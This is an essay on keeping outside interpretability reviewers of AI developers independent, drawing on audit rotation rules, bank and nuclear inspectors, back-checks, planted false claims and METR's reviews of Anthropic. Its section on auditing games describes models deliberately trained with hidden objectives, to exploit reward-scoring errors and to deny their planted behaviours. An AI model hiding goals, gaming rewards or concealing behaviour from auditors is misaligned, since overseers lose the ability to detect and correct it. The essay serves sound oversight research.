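Rotation can replace the lead reviewer or the whole organisation. A new lead has no friends at the developer and no earlier verdicts to defend, but still works for an organisation with friends there and verdicts to defend. Replacing the organisation removes that problem but loses most of the accumulated knowledge. A replacement organisation is also less certain to exist in interpretability than in accounting.

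### The rules for financial auditors

The United States requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from auditing a public company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the lead's work, has served on that company's audit in each of the previous five fiscal years. FindLaw explains that the SEC's detailed rules go further than the Act by making both partners stay away for five years before they can return. Other partners on the audit can serve for seven years and must then take two years off.

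The European Union rotates firms too. Article 17 of Regulation 537/2014, reprinted in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, sets these limits for listed companies, banks and insurers:

- An audit firm can serve the same company for at most ten years, including renewals.
- A member state can extend this to 20 years if the company holds a public tender for the audit that takes effect when the first limit expires, or to 24 years if two or more firms audit the company jointly from then on.
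- A regulator can exceptionally allow up to two more years on the same conditions.
- The departing firm must stay away for four years.
- The key partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three. The firm also has to rotate its senior staff gradually, as individuals and not as a whole team.

Member states can also choose a shorter limit. Mazars' *Europe's new experiment* (2017) reports that Bulgaria chose seven years and Italy and Portugal nine, while most countries allowed 20 years with a tender. Accountancy Europe (2022) describes the limit's purpose as reducing the familiarity threat. Countries that share this purpose chose limits from seven years to more than 20, so the ten-year figure is not a precise estimate of when familiarity becomes dangerous.

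Limits on how long interpretability reviewers may stay could copy two details of how the EU counts an audit firm's years with a client. A firm that leaves for less than four years and then returns doesn't get a new ten-year allowance, according to guidance from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators. Years served by a firm that the auditor has since bought also count. Current assignments at AI developers last for weeks or months, so a reviewer could work with one developer for a decade without signing a long contract. The count should therefore start with the first assignment, paid or unpaid, and continue through short breaks.

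The United States also considered making companies rotate audit firms. In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, asked for comments on a mandatory limit. Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011) reports that the board's chairman, James Doty, complained that inspectors were still finding "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors. It also quotes Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had studied both kinds of rotation and thought that companies would gain little by changing firms as well as partners.

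Most of the more than 600 comment letters opposed the idea, largely because of the cost and the loss of knowledge. The best-known cost estimate came from a 2003 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Nearly all the largest audit firms told the GAO that changing firms would raise first-year audit costs by more than 20 per cent. Those firms knew the costs best, but they also stood to lose their oldest clients.

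In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but by early 2014 the board had dropped the project, facing political opposition and lacking clear evidence that the rule would help. The episode therefore doesn't show that firm rotation fails.

### What Wirecard can and can't explain

Supporters of rotation often cite Wirecard, a German payments company. Ernst & Young (EY) audited and approved its accounts for every year from 2009 to 2018. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, appeared not to exist. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

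The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY failed to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. A long relationship could explain this, because auditors who have worked with a client for years may feel awkward asking for proof that the money exists.

KPMG's experience seems to support this, but the firm had two advantages that a new annual auditor would have lacked in 2015. The *Financial Times* had already published detailed allegations when Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special investigation in October 2019, and KPMG had instructions to investigate them. Six months later, it reported that it couldn't verify a large part of the company's profits. Confirming a balance with the bank is also a basic test that an auditor should carry out however long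 it has held the job.

A ten-year limit wouldn't have helped much either, because EY would have left just after approving the 2018 accounts. A five-year limit would have brought in a new firm for the 2014 accounts. Prosecutors say the accounts were false from 2015 at the latest, so the new firm would have faced the fraud in its second year, while still learning the business. EY also changed the partners who signed the accounts during the decade, but this didn't expose the fraud.

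Germany nevertheless tightened its rules in 2021, abolishing the extensions beyond ten years and cutting the limit for partners from seven years to five. The shorter limits may be sensible, but one disaster can't justify a particular number, since many companies have kept an auditor for ten years without a similar disaster.

For interpretability, EY's failure to get confirmation from the bank is more instructive than its ten years as auditor. A reviewer makes a similar mistake by accepting a file of activations from the developer instead of recording them from the model. A new reviewer who doesn't know which systems produce the file may be even more likely to make it.

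### Are new auditors better?

If familiarity steadily weakens auditors, failures should become more common the longer they stay. Several studies have found the opposite.

*Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared US companies that regulators cited for fraudulent accounts from 1990 to 2001 with a matched set of other companies, and with all the non-fraud companies for which data were available. It found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a company, and found no evidence that it was more likely after long service. *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) looked at 117 companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998, and found that auditors had more often failed to warn of trouble in their early years with a company.

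These results don't necessarily mean that forcing a company to change its auditor would cause more failures. Nearly all the companies in such studies changed auditors voluntarily or were young enough to be on their first one. A company hiding something may dismiss an auditor who asks too many questions, and a cautious auditor may resign from a risky client. New auditors then get more than their share of bad companies, while the relationships that last 20 years are mostly with companies that never gave anyone a reason to leave. This could produce the early failures even if every auditor were equally good in every year.

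Countries that force companies to change audit firms provide better evidence. Italy has required this of listed companies since the 1970s, with three-year contracts that a company could renew twice. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) covers Italian listed companies from 1985 to 2004. Auditors seemed to insist on more cautious accounts in their last three-year contract than in the first two. DeAngelo's model of expected fees would predict this, because an auditor in its last contract knows it can't win a renewal. But the auditor also knows the company best by then, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

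*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) measured the effects of mandatory auditor changes in Italy. Incoming auditors worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in the first year but charged about 16 per cent less, and they more than recovered the discount later. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Since the law set the date of each change, the new auditors can't have inherited bad companies because of a dispute, so it is more likely that inexperience causes some of the early failures.

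South Korea required companies to change audit firms every six years from 2006, but later abandoned the rule. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in audit quality after forced rotations, although fees were higher than before the rule.

Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 also forced all its clients to change audit firms. Some followed their old Andersen team to its new employer, while others got a new team as well. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) compared 407 of these companies and found no clear improvement in the accounts of those that left their old team. The companies chose whether to follow their team, so some of the selection problem remains.

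The studies provide fairly good evidence that auditors do weaker work in their first years with a client, and little evidence that their work gets worse after many years. But most of the studies infer audit quality from accruals or similar accounting measures, which can easily miss a problem that an auditor tactfully left unmentioned. They also provide little evidence about independence in appearance. An investor may reasonably distrust an auditor that has served the same company for 40 years, even if its audits are fine.

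Newcomers are probably weaker reviewers in interpretability too, and the gap may be larger than in financial auditing. A new financial auditor knows what a balance sheet should contain, but each AI developer has its own internal tools, and there is no accepted standard for documenting a feature. But some of an experienced reviewer's knowledge goes out of date whenever the developer replaces its model, so a tenth year probably adds less than it does in accounting.

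### Changing the lead and keeping the firm

Studies of partner rotation are somewhat more encouraging. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied audit adjustments in China, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Auditors required significantly more adjustments in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

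Adjustments are a more direct measure than accruals because they record auditors changing the client's figures. The increase in a departing partner's last year may occur because the partner knows a colleague will soon look through the same files and prefers to correct old problems before someone else finds them. The lead of an interpretability review would have the same reason to recheck an old deception feature if a successor had a definite start date.

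Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, also found that audit quality improved in the three years after rotation at 273 Chinese listed companies. The improvement was strongest in provinces where many audit firms competed and legal institutions were weak. They found no improvement where a few firms dominated the market or where the law was more developed. Rotation may therefore help less in interpretability, where a handful of organisations do almost all the outside reviewing of frontier developers.

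Results elsewhere conflict. In Taiwan, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2009) found little sign that compulsory partner rotation improved audits. In the United States, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found lower reporting quality in the first years under a new partner. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found that companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived, but made new errors about as often as before.

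These findings may be more compatible than they look. A new partner can spot an old mistake that the previous partner had stopped noticing, but can also make new ones because they don't know the business yet. Whether rotation looks good then depends on which effect a researcher measures. A review team can try to catch old mistakes without adding new ones by keeping experienced people beside the new lead.

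The lead reviewer also has to stay away for a reasonable time, because a year's break does little for independence if they expect to return. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* used Chinese data to examine partners who returned to a former client after their compulsory break. They tended to treat the client more favourably than other partners did, judging by how often they qualified their opinion of its accounts.

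### Resident bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that US bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similarly placed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

| | How long one person can stay | What happens after a bad finding | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
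| Lead examiner at a large bank, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Five years | The regulator can restrict or stop the bank's activities | The regulator |
| Resident nuclear inspector, NRC | Seven years | The NRC can fine the operator or order a shutdown | The NRC |
| METR's team at Anthropic | No announced limit | METR can publish its analysis | Either side |

Bank examiners and the evaluators Anthropic proposes differ far more in their powers than in how long they stay. The banking-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill explains in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, that examiners can tell a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace managers. In extreme cases, regulators can close the bank. Anthropic's proposed evaluators can investigate and report but have no legal power to stop a model's training or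 release. Hill says that if a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

Hill's point goes a little too far for METR, which, unlike a compliance department, can publish a critical report against the company's wishes. But it does affect how long a reviewer should stay. A bank examiner who grows friendly with the staff still works for an agency that can order changes, and supervisors outside the bank can overrule the examiner. METR has only its judgment and its willingness to publish, so it could lose nearly all its usefulness if its reviewers grow friendly with Anthropic's staff.

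Resident examiners also have a mixed record. Hill acknowledges that they failed to prevent major bank failures and that, after the financial crisis, critics accused them of being too close to the banks. The best inside account comes from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest US banks, asked him to find out why its staff had not acted sooner.

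Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, who described supervisors deferring to the banks, waiting for consensus and being afraid to contradict their superiors. Some examiners depended on a bank's goodwill for information and avoided upsetting the bank, although they had the legal right to demand what they needed. One employee told Beim that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in".

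This is one person's impression from a small set of interviews, given after a crisis, when people look for explanations. Still, if deference can set in within three weeks, a five-year limit comes far too late to prevent it. A newcomer to a deferential team will probably learn its habits from colleagues before getting to know anyone at the bank.

Carmen Segarra's later case suggests the same problem. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 in an effort to bring in more experts, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed fired her after seven months, and she alleged in a lawsuit that her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case on legal grounds without deciding who was right. Her experience can't prove capture, but it illustrates how an organisation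 can keep its earlier judgment even after bringing in someone new. Rotating individuals works only if the new lead has the authority to issue a different verdict.

Not all bank regulators limit how long their staff may stay assigned to a bank. In June 2026 the GAO repeated its concern that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has no rotation requirement for the case managers on its supervisory teams (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). The head of the OCC announced in September that he would limit how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee, as part of a wider effort to narrow supervision (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee then urged regulators to scrap recent policies that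 make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Spending less time at a bank may keep examiners from getting too close to its staff, but it also means they see less of what happens there.

Besides limiting how long its residents stay, the NRC tries to keep them independent in other ways. It places at least two at most sites, and its managers visit partly to check that they remain objective. Specialist inspectors from regional offices also come in for particular tests, so the residents are not the only inspectors.

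Even under this system, the NRC missed one of the worst equipment failures in the history of American nuclear power. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. NRC staff had seen signs of the leak earlier but not followed them up. Investigators blamed poor communication, too few staff for the workload and a failure to recognise what the acid deposits meant. A shorter stay would have fixed none of these problems, and an interpretability reviewer can miss a faulty monitor for similar reasons.

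### What each change of reviewer costs

Suppose it costs $0.6 million to bring a new review team up to speed. Over a term of $T$ years, that comes to

$$\frac{\$0.6\text{m}}{T}$$

a year, or $0.2 million over three years, $0.12 million over five and $0.06 million over ten. Extending the term from three years to five therefore saves $0.08 million a year, while five more years save only another $0.06 million. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models, so the developer shouldn't use them as an argument for keeping a reviewer indefinitely.

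The faults a newcomer misses matter more. In an invented example, a team misses 30 per cent of serious faults in its first year, 20 per cent in its second and 15 per cent in its third. After that, the rate either rises by 3 percentage points each year because of familiarity or stays at 15 per cent.

| Length of term | Start-up cost per year | Average share missed if familiarity grows | Average share missed if it doesn't |
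|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.20m | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 5 years | $0.12m | 20.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 years | $0.06m | 25.4% | 17.0% |

If familiarity grows, five years is slightly better than three and clearly better than ten, but if it doesn't, the longest term is best. The audit studies mostly support the last column, while the interviews at the New York Fed support a more pessimistic view than either column. Nobody has comparable figures for interpretability reviewers. Until someone does, a term of three to five years is a reasonable choice, because three and five years give similar results in both cases.

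A team can also keep its experience by replacing members one at a time. If it has three members and each costs $0.2 million to train, replacing one every year costs $0.2 million a year. Replacing all three every third year costs the same on average, but leaves the team with no experience of the developer's systems in one year out of three. With gradual replacement, two members always have at least a year's experience. The EU asks audit firms to rotate their senior staff gradually.

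### Are there enough organisations to rotate?

Rotating whole organisations requires several that are qualified, free of serious conflicts and willing. If the developer needs $k$ reviewers at a time, each serves for $T$ years and each must then stay away for $G$ years, the number of organisations has to be at least

$$N \ge k \cdot \frac{T+G}{T}$$

With one reviewer at a time and the EU's limits of ten years on and four off, this gives 1.4, so two organisations are enough. With three-year terms and the same four-year gap, it gives 2.33, so the developer needs three. Having two reviewers at a time with these shorter terms would require five.

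Suppose eight organisations in the world could do an interpretability review of a frontier model. Two have sold the developer the tools it used for its claims, one is partly owned by the developer, and a rival controls another. A fifth has just hired the researcher who trained the dictionary and has nobody else to lead the work. That leaves three, which is just enough for three-year terms with one reviewer at a time. If one of them closes or declines, the developer has to accept a reviewer with a conflict, bring back a previous reviewer early or go without a review.

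The actual pool of reviewers may be no larger. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it isn't mainly an interpretability organisation. Apollo Research said in September that it had been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, and it now has an assignment at OpenAI. If METR and Apollo swapped developers, each company would get a new reviewer, but the two organisations' staff would still read the same papers and know many of the same people. Rotation would reset their relationships with one developer's employees but do little about assumptions the whole field shares.

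Replacing METR at Anthropic today would also reduce outside scrutiny. 春夏冬 describes three levels of access there, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what to provide for a narrow question, and nothing can be published without its approval. Other evaluators are still at lower levels, so a replacement would probably see less and have less freedom to report what it finds. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators at the top level, which would make rotation much more practical.

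### Choose the terms

The main options look like this if training a three-person team costs $0.6 million and a departing organisation has to stay away for four years:

| Arrangement | Start-up cost per year | Organisations needed | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lead every three years | $0.07m | 1 | The rest of the team and the organisation's earlier verdicts |
| Replace one of the three members every year | $0.20m | 1 | The organisation's earlier verdicts |
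| Replace the organisation every six years | $0.10m | 2 | Only what the old reviewer hands over |
| Use two organisations with six-year terms that start three years apart | $0.20m, plus the cost of a second review | 4 | One experienced organisation |

Overlapping terms are the best of these options where enough organisations exist. The newcomer can ask the experienced reviewer where the logs are instead of relying on the developer, and the experienced reviewer knows that someone with no stake in its earlier verdicts is reading the same evidence. The EU accepts a similar argument when it lets companies that appoint joint auditors keep them for longer. However, the two reviewers need to write separate verdicts, or the newcomer may adopt the experienced reviewer's view.

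For now, replacing reviewers gradually within one organisation is more realistic. The contract could limit the lead to three years and everyone else to five, with no more than one planned departure a year. It could also bar former leads from returning for at least three years. The incoming lead should be free to reopen any earlier verdict. The organisation could serve for six years, with one extra year if no suitable replacement is available and a body other than the developer agrees.

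Each departing lead should leave a file that someone new to the work could use. It should include the verdicts the lead was least sure about, which are the most valuable item and the easiest to leave out, along with the test cases and seeds, the features that failed and the requests the developer refused.

At Anthropic, this file would have to stay inside the company's systems. Anthropic's agreement with METR separates the six team members from the rest of METR's staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects confidential information but also means that a METR colleague who joins the team starts out knowing little more than an outsider. The contract should therefore give the new member access at least two months before the old one leaves.

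## Test whether the reviewer finds errors

A reviewer that owns no shares in the developer, refuses its money and leaves on schedule can still accept a weak claim about a deception feature. The environmental auditors in Gujarat had valid certificates and changed clients every three years, but many of their readings were false. Rules about ties remove reasons to be lenient, but they can't show whether a reviewer is lenient. Finding that out requires comparing its verdicts with another reviewer's or with known answers.

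### Repeat part of the review

In a back-check, a second reviewer repeats part of the work without knowing what the first one concluded. Someone other than the developer or the first reviewer should choose both the second reviewer and the parts to repeat. They should pick the parts only after the first reviewer has handed in its verdicts, so that the first reviewer can't take extra care over those parts.

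The second reviewer has to start from the model. It should record the activations again, write its own test cases and retrain at least one dictionary. If it only reads the first reviewer's notes, it will catch arithmetic errors but not a bad choice of control behaviours.

If the second reviewer repeats a random share $f$ of the judgments and $b$ of them are bad, the chance that it looks at one or more bad ones is roughly

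$$1-(1-f)^b$$

If a second reviewer repeats a fifth of the judgments, chosen at random, the chance of including a bad one is 49 per cent when there are three and only 20 per cent when there is one. A single judgment can decide the verdict, so the second reviewer should always repeat the one or two that the verdict depends on and choose the rest at random.

One disagreement about a feature doesn't prove leniency, but honest disagreements should go both ways. If the two reviewers differ on ten judgments, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that luck alone would make the first kinder to the developer on at least nine. The second reviewer might be unusually harsh, and a third opinion on two or three of the ten would help to settle that.

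### Fix the analysis before seeing the results

A reviewer can also make its own leniency easier to spot by writing down its analysis plan before it sees any results and having someone else keep a dated copy. The plan might state that the reviewer will call a deception feature confirmed only if the necessity score is above 0.5 in four out of five retrained dictionaries. If the score is 0.25 and the report calls the claim "partly supported", readers can see that the reviewer relaxed its standard. The reviewer may have had a good reason, such as redundant pathways in the model, but it has to give that reason publicly.

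Medical trials suggest that requiring researchers to name their main outcome in advance can change results a lot. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 57 per cent of them found a significant benefit. After that, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 8 per cent did. The trials also changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

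A lenient reviewer can still write a lenient plan, with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the back-checker should see the plan before work begins. A reviewer that doesn't yet know the developer's tools could spend a week trying them on an older model, finalize its plan, and then run it on the model under review.

### Build flaws with known answers

To test whether a reviewer finds errors, someone has to make a false claim on purpose and see whether the reviewer reports it, because back-checks and plans don't reveal whether a claim is true.

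Researchers already do something close to this in auditing games, where one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train such models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

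In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about it. Using ordinary chat, the agent named the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

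Interpretability tools may still be useful to a skilled person despite that result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced good evidence, the agent sometimes ignored it, failed to pick it out from the noise or failed to turn it into a guess. But a reviewer whose only method is a sparse autoencoder should probably worry.

How researchers plant a flaw also greatly affects how easy it is to find. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool led to the right answer in more than 80 per cent of runs. When they had learned it from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and hardly at all after the stronger training against confession. A tester could therefore make almost any reviewer look good or bad by choosing how to plant the flaw. Before using a planted flaw to judge a reviewer, the tester should measure how often a capable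 team with no stake in the result can find it.

Auditing games mostly measure skill. The teams know that something is probably wrong, they win by finding it, and they have no relationship with a developer to protect. A reviewer who does well in a game could still write a lenient report about a company they hope to work for.

### Plant false claims in a real review

The tester can hide false claims among the real ones in an actual review to test whether reviewers are willing to report errors as well as able to find them. One planted claim might present a fiction-writing feature as a deception feature, and another might give a detector's pooled score as its score on spontaneous lies. The planted claims should be mistakes a developer could plausibly make, because reviewers would spot absurd ones and realize they were being tested.

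The contract should state that some claims may be false, but not how many or which ones. The developer's staff will have to help with the test, since the material comes from their systems, but as few of them as possible should know which claims are false. The tester gives a list of the planted claims to a third party before the review starts and removes them before anything is published.

Suppose the tester plants five false claims and flags a reviewer that reports two or fewer. If the reviewer reports each false claim with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

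$$P(\text{flag})=\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance of reporting each false claim | Flagged with five planted claims (two or fewer reported) | Flagged with ten planted claims (five or fewer reported) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 83% |

With five claims, the test misses about a third of the weak reviewers. If one reviewer in five is weak, about a quarter of those it flags will be good reviewers who had bad luck. A flag should lead to another round of testing, not dismissal, because a good reviewer would fail two rounds in a row only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

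The arithmetic assumes that each planted claim is a separate test. If all five can be caught only by retraining the dictionary, a reviewer that skips this step will miss every one. In the extreme case where a reviewer catches all five or none, the test flags the good reviewer 20 per cent of the time and the weak one 60 per cent, so it distinguishes them much less well. The tester should plant different kinds of fault.

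It is also unclear what success rate to expect from an honest reviewer. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Reviewers with that detection rate would be flagged about 85 per cent of the time in the five-claim test, even if they had not been captured. Interpretability reviewers should do better because they get weeks rather than hours, but the threshold needs to be based on trials with real teams.

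A reviewer that rejected every claim would catch all five false ones but would be useless. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore want any measured detection rate published with the false-alarm rate. AuditBench doesn't do this, since it counts a run as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are false alarms.

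Measuring a reviewer's false alarms requires claims that are definitely true, which are scarce in interpretability. The tester can use very narrow claims that anyone with access could check by recomputing the result, such as "this feature is more active on these 200 lies the model was instructed to tell than on these 200 true answers".

If a reviewer needs three working days for each claim, five planted claims take 15 days. Planting one or two in each review would spread out the work, but it might then take a couple of years to learn much about a reviewer.

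### Weak skill, too little access or capture?

A reviewer that misses planted claims may be captured, but it may also lack skill or have been unable to see the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that an audit reveals a fault by multiplying three things, and their approach adapts easily to interpretability:

$$P(\text{fault reported}) = e \times c \times d$$

Here $e$ is the chance that the reviewer has access to the evidence, $c$ is the chance that it then notices the fault, and $d$ is the chance that it reports a fault it has noticed. A reviewer that sees everything, notices 40 per cent of faults and reports them all scores 0.4. So does one that notices 80 per cent and reports half of them. The planted-claim test can't distinguish these reviewers, but further tests can:

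| Possible cause | What to do | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak skill | Give the reviewer similar claims about an open model, with full access | It misses those too |
| Too little access | Give a team with a good record the same access, and read the log of refused requests | The good team also fails, or the developer refused the evidence that mattered |
| Capture | Compare the reviewer's notes with its report, and give it similar claims without the developer's name | The fault is in the notes but not in the report, or the reviewer is stricter when it doesn't know whose claim it is |

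The team that failed in the game run by Marks and colleagues is a reminder to check access before blaming anyone.

Neither comparison would reveal a reviewer who shares the developers' assumptions, because the reviewer's notes would match the report and every developer would get the same generous treatment. Sharing those assumptions looks like a lack of skill, and the best way to notice it is to show the same claims to someone trained outside the field.

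Small samples can be misleading here too. Suppose a reviewer catches four out of five false claims when the developer's name is hidden and two out of five when it is visible. Even if the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The tester should combine results from several reviews before accusing anyone of favouring a developer.

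### How to read a track record

Most people who have to decide whether to trust a reviewer can't test it by planting errors. They have only its past reports, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best record available.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. News coverage repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested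 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's review is evidence against simple deference to Anthropic. METR compared a private document with the public one and told readers that the public wording understated the acceleration, even though Anthropic could redact parts of the review. Months earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised Anthropic's February report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

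But one disagreement proves little. This one was over a small gap, and METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. METR may also have risked very little by disagreeing. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't on the project, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company preparing to sell shares might even welcome an outsider's finding that its research is going faster than it had admitted.

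On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have just repeated what it already believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the finding fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, but notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders can't settle who was right because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

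A reader who remembers only a reviewer's public disagreements with the developer will trust the reviewer too much. Suppose an independent reviewer publicly disagrees in 40 per cent of its reviews and a deferential one in 20 per cent, which are invented rates. A reader who starts out 50 per cent confident that the reviewer is independent should be 67 per cent confident after one disagreement, but only 46 per cent confident if the same reviewer also agreed with the developer in three other reviews. A reviewer should still agree when the developer is right.

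Reviews that agree with the developer are also informative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low. It lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, none serious enough to overturn the conclusion, while an earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant. The count might have fallen because the developer fixed its report or because the reviewer gave way. METR says that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the issues, and that some on the final list were new. A reviewer could remove the doubt by publishing every issue it raised and noting whether the developer fixed each one or the reviewer changed its mind.

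Readers should also check what the developer could have stopped from being published. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR and based on the risk report alone, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a developer has a veto, only the reviews it allows are published, so a run of mild reviews is weaker evidence than it seems.

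### When the reviewer uses the developer's model

A reviewer with no ties to the developer's staff can still depend on the developer's AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of its free Anthropic tokens for data analysis. This saves a small team a lot of time, but in an interpretability review, the developer may have used its own model to label a feature "deception". If the reviewer checks the label with the same model, the reviewer will probably get the same answer, even if the feature actually responds to any invented story.

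The developer may also be able to read what the reviewer types into the model, including test cases it hasn't used yet. The contract should forbid this.

Ghanem and Al-Bander deal with shared models by dividing independence into three kinds, each with a grade from 0 to 3. They wrote the scheme for audits of AI agents in business, but it fits interpretability reviews well:

| Grade | Principal: who controls the reviewer? | Substrate: what do the two sides' AI tools share? | Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed? |
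|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reviewer checks its own work | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The AI system, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | The same organisation | Tools or hosting, but not the same model version | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | At most a cloud provider | Only someone who fakes a record before it is signed and logged with an outside witness |
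| 3 | A third party appoints and pays it, with enforceable access | No AI component, or anyone can rerun the checks without the developer | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that certifies the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point is enough to spoil a review. A regulator's own reviewer gets a 0 if it relies on the developer's model to check that model. If either side won't disclose which AI tools it uses, the substrate grade is at most 1.

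Under these rules, METR's November assessment of Anthropic would probably score no more than 1. METR took no payment, but it relied on Anthropic's records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. However honest METR was, its independence couldn't protect readers from a mistake or omission in those records.

The substrate grade rests on the fact that reviewers with the same tools tend to miss the same faults. If $n$ reviewers' misses have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth only

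$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At 0.5, even a thousand reviewers would be worth no more than two.

They explain the correlation by supposing that a shared component sometimes makes everybody miss a fault. If that happens with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise each of $k$ reviewers misses it with probability $q$, the chance that all of them miss it is

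$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)q^k$$

Adding reviewers reduces the second term but not $\gamma$. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and the correlation is 0.44, $\gamma$ could be as high as 4.6 per cent, while two independent reviewers would both miss only 1 per cent. One reviewer with different tools could then be more useful than any number of reviewers who use the developer's tools.

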